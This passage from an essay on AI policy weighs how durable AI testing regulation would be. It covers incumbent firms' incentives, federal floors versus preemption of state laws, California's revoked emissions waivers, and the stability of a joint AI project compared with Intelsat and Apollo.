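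The same could happen with AI testing. Once laboratory A has built its $60 million testing system, repeal would save it only $5 million per model but would save B $20 million. A would then have a commercial reason to defend the law, as would the firms that sell audits. This is close to what Sacks objects to, and the two are hard to separate because A may defend the rule against repeal while also lobbying for tests that its own tools pass easily. A regulator that chooses the tests itself can keep A's support for the law and limit A's influence over the tests.

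A federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states exceed them would keep a second enforcer in place. If Congress instead replaces the state laws with a single federal one, a hostile administration can end enforcement everywhere by doing nothing. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the federal government stops enforcing its law in the next four years, and a 30 per cent chance that California stops enforcing its own. If the two were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 6 per cent. The real chance is higher, because a recession or a fear of losing to China would affect both governments, but it is still below the 20 per cent risk of relying on federal enforcement alone. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standard would add to the protection.

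Congress can stop states from exceeding a federal floor, even after allowing it. For decades, California could set stricter limits on car emissions than the federal ones if the federal government granted a waiver, and other states could copy them. In 2025, Congress and the president revoked several of these waivers, including one for rules that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. Carmakers that had invested in electric models for California's market lost some of the advantage they had expected. A statutory floor would be more secure if states could exceed it without a waiver.

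### Whether a joint project would last longer

A joint project would in some ways be harder to undo than a regulation. Once the companies had merged their staff and computers, the government could not restore the old competitors by signing an order. Members would also own shares that they would not want to lose. Governments controlled Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his plan, for 37 years before privatising it in 2001.

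A project that relied on public money would be more exposed. A project on the Apollo scale that Berg and Ho considered would need about $244 billion a year, roughly 3,000 times the cost of the 200-person agency above. Congress would have to approve that sum every year, in competition with defence and pensions. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and the agency cancelled the last three planned landings in 1970. In 1993, Congress stopped building a giant particle accelerator in Texas after spending about $2 billion on it.

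Unlike the Moon landing program, a joint AI project could sell what it made. With enough revenue, it would no longer depend on Congress, so it would last longer but be harder for voters to control. Its safety rules might not last as long as the project. A new president could appoint managers who cut the testing period, and no rival, state or court would have an obvious right to object. Under MacAskill's voting rules, the other founding members could stop this only if it counted as a major decision.

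If the project collapsed, its engineers would know how to build the most advanced models and could start or join competing companies within months. Those companies would race without any safety standard unless a law still covered developers outside the project. MacAskill's plan includes such a law, with limits on outside training. A legislature that chose a joint project would have good reason to write that law to outlast the project.
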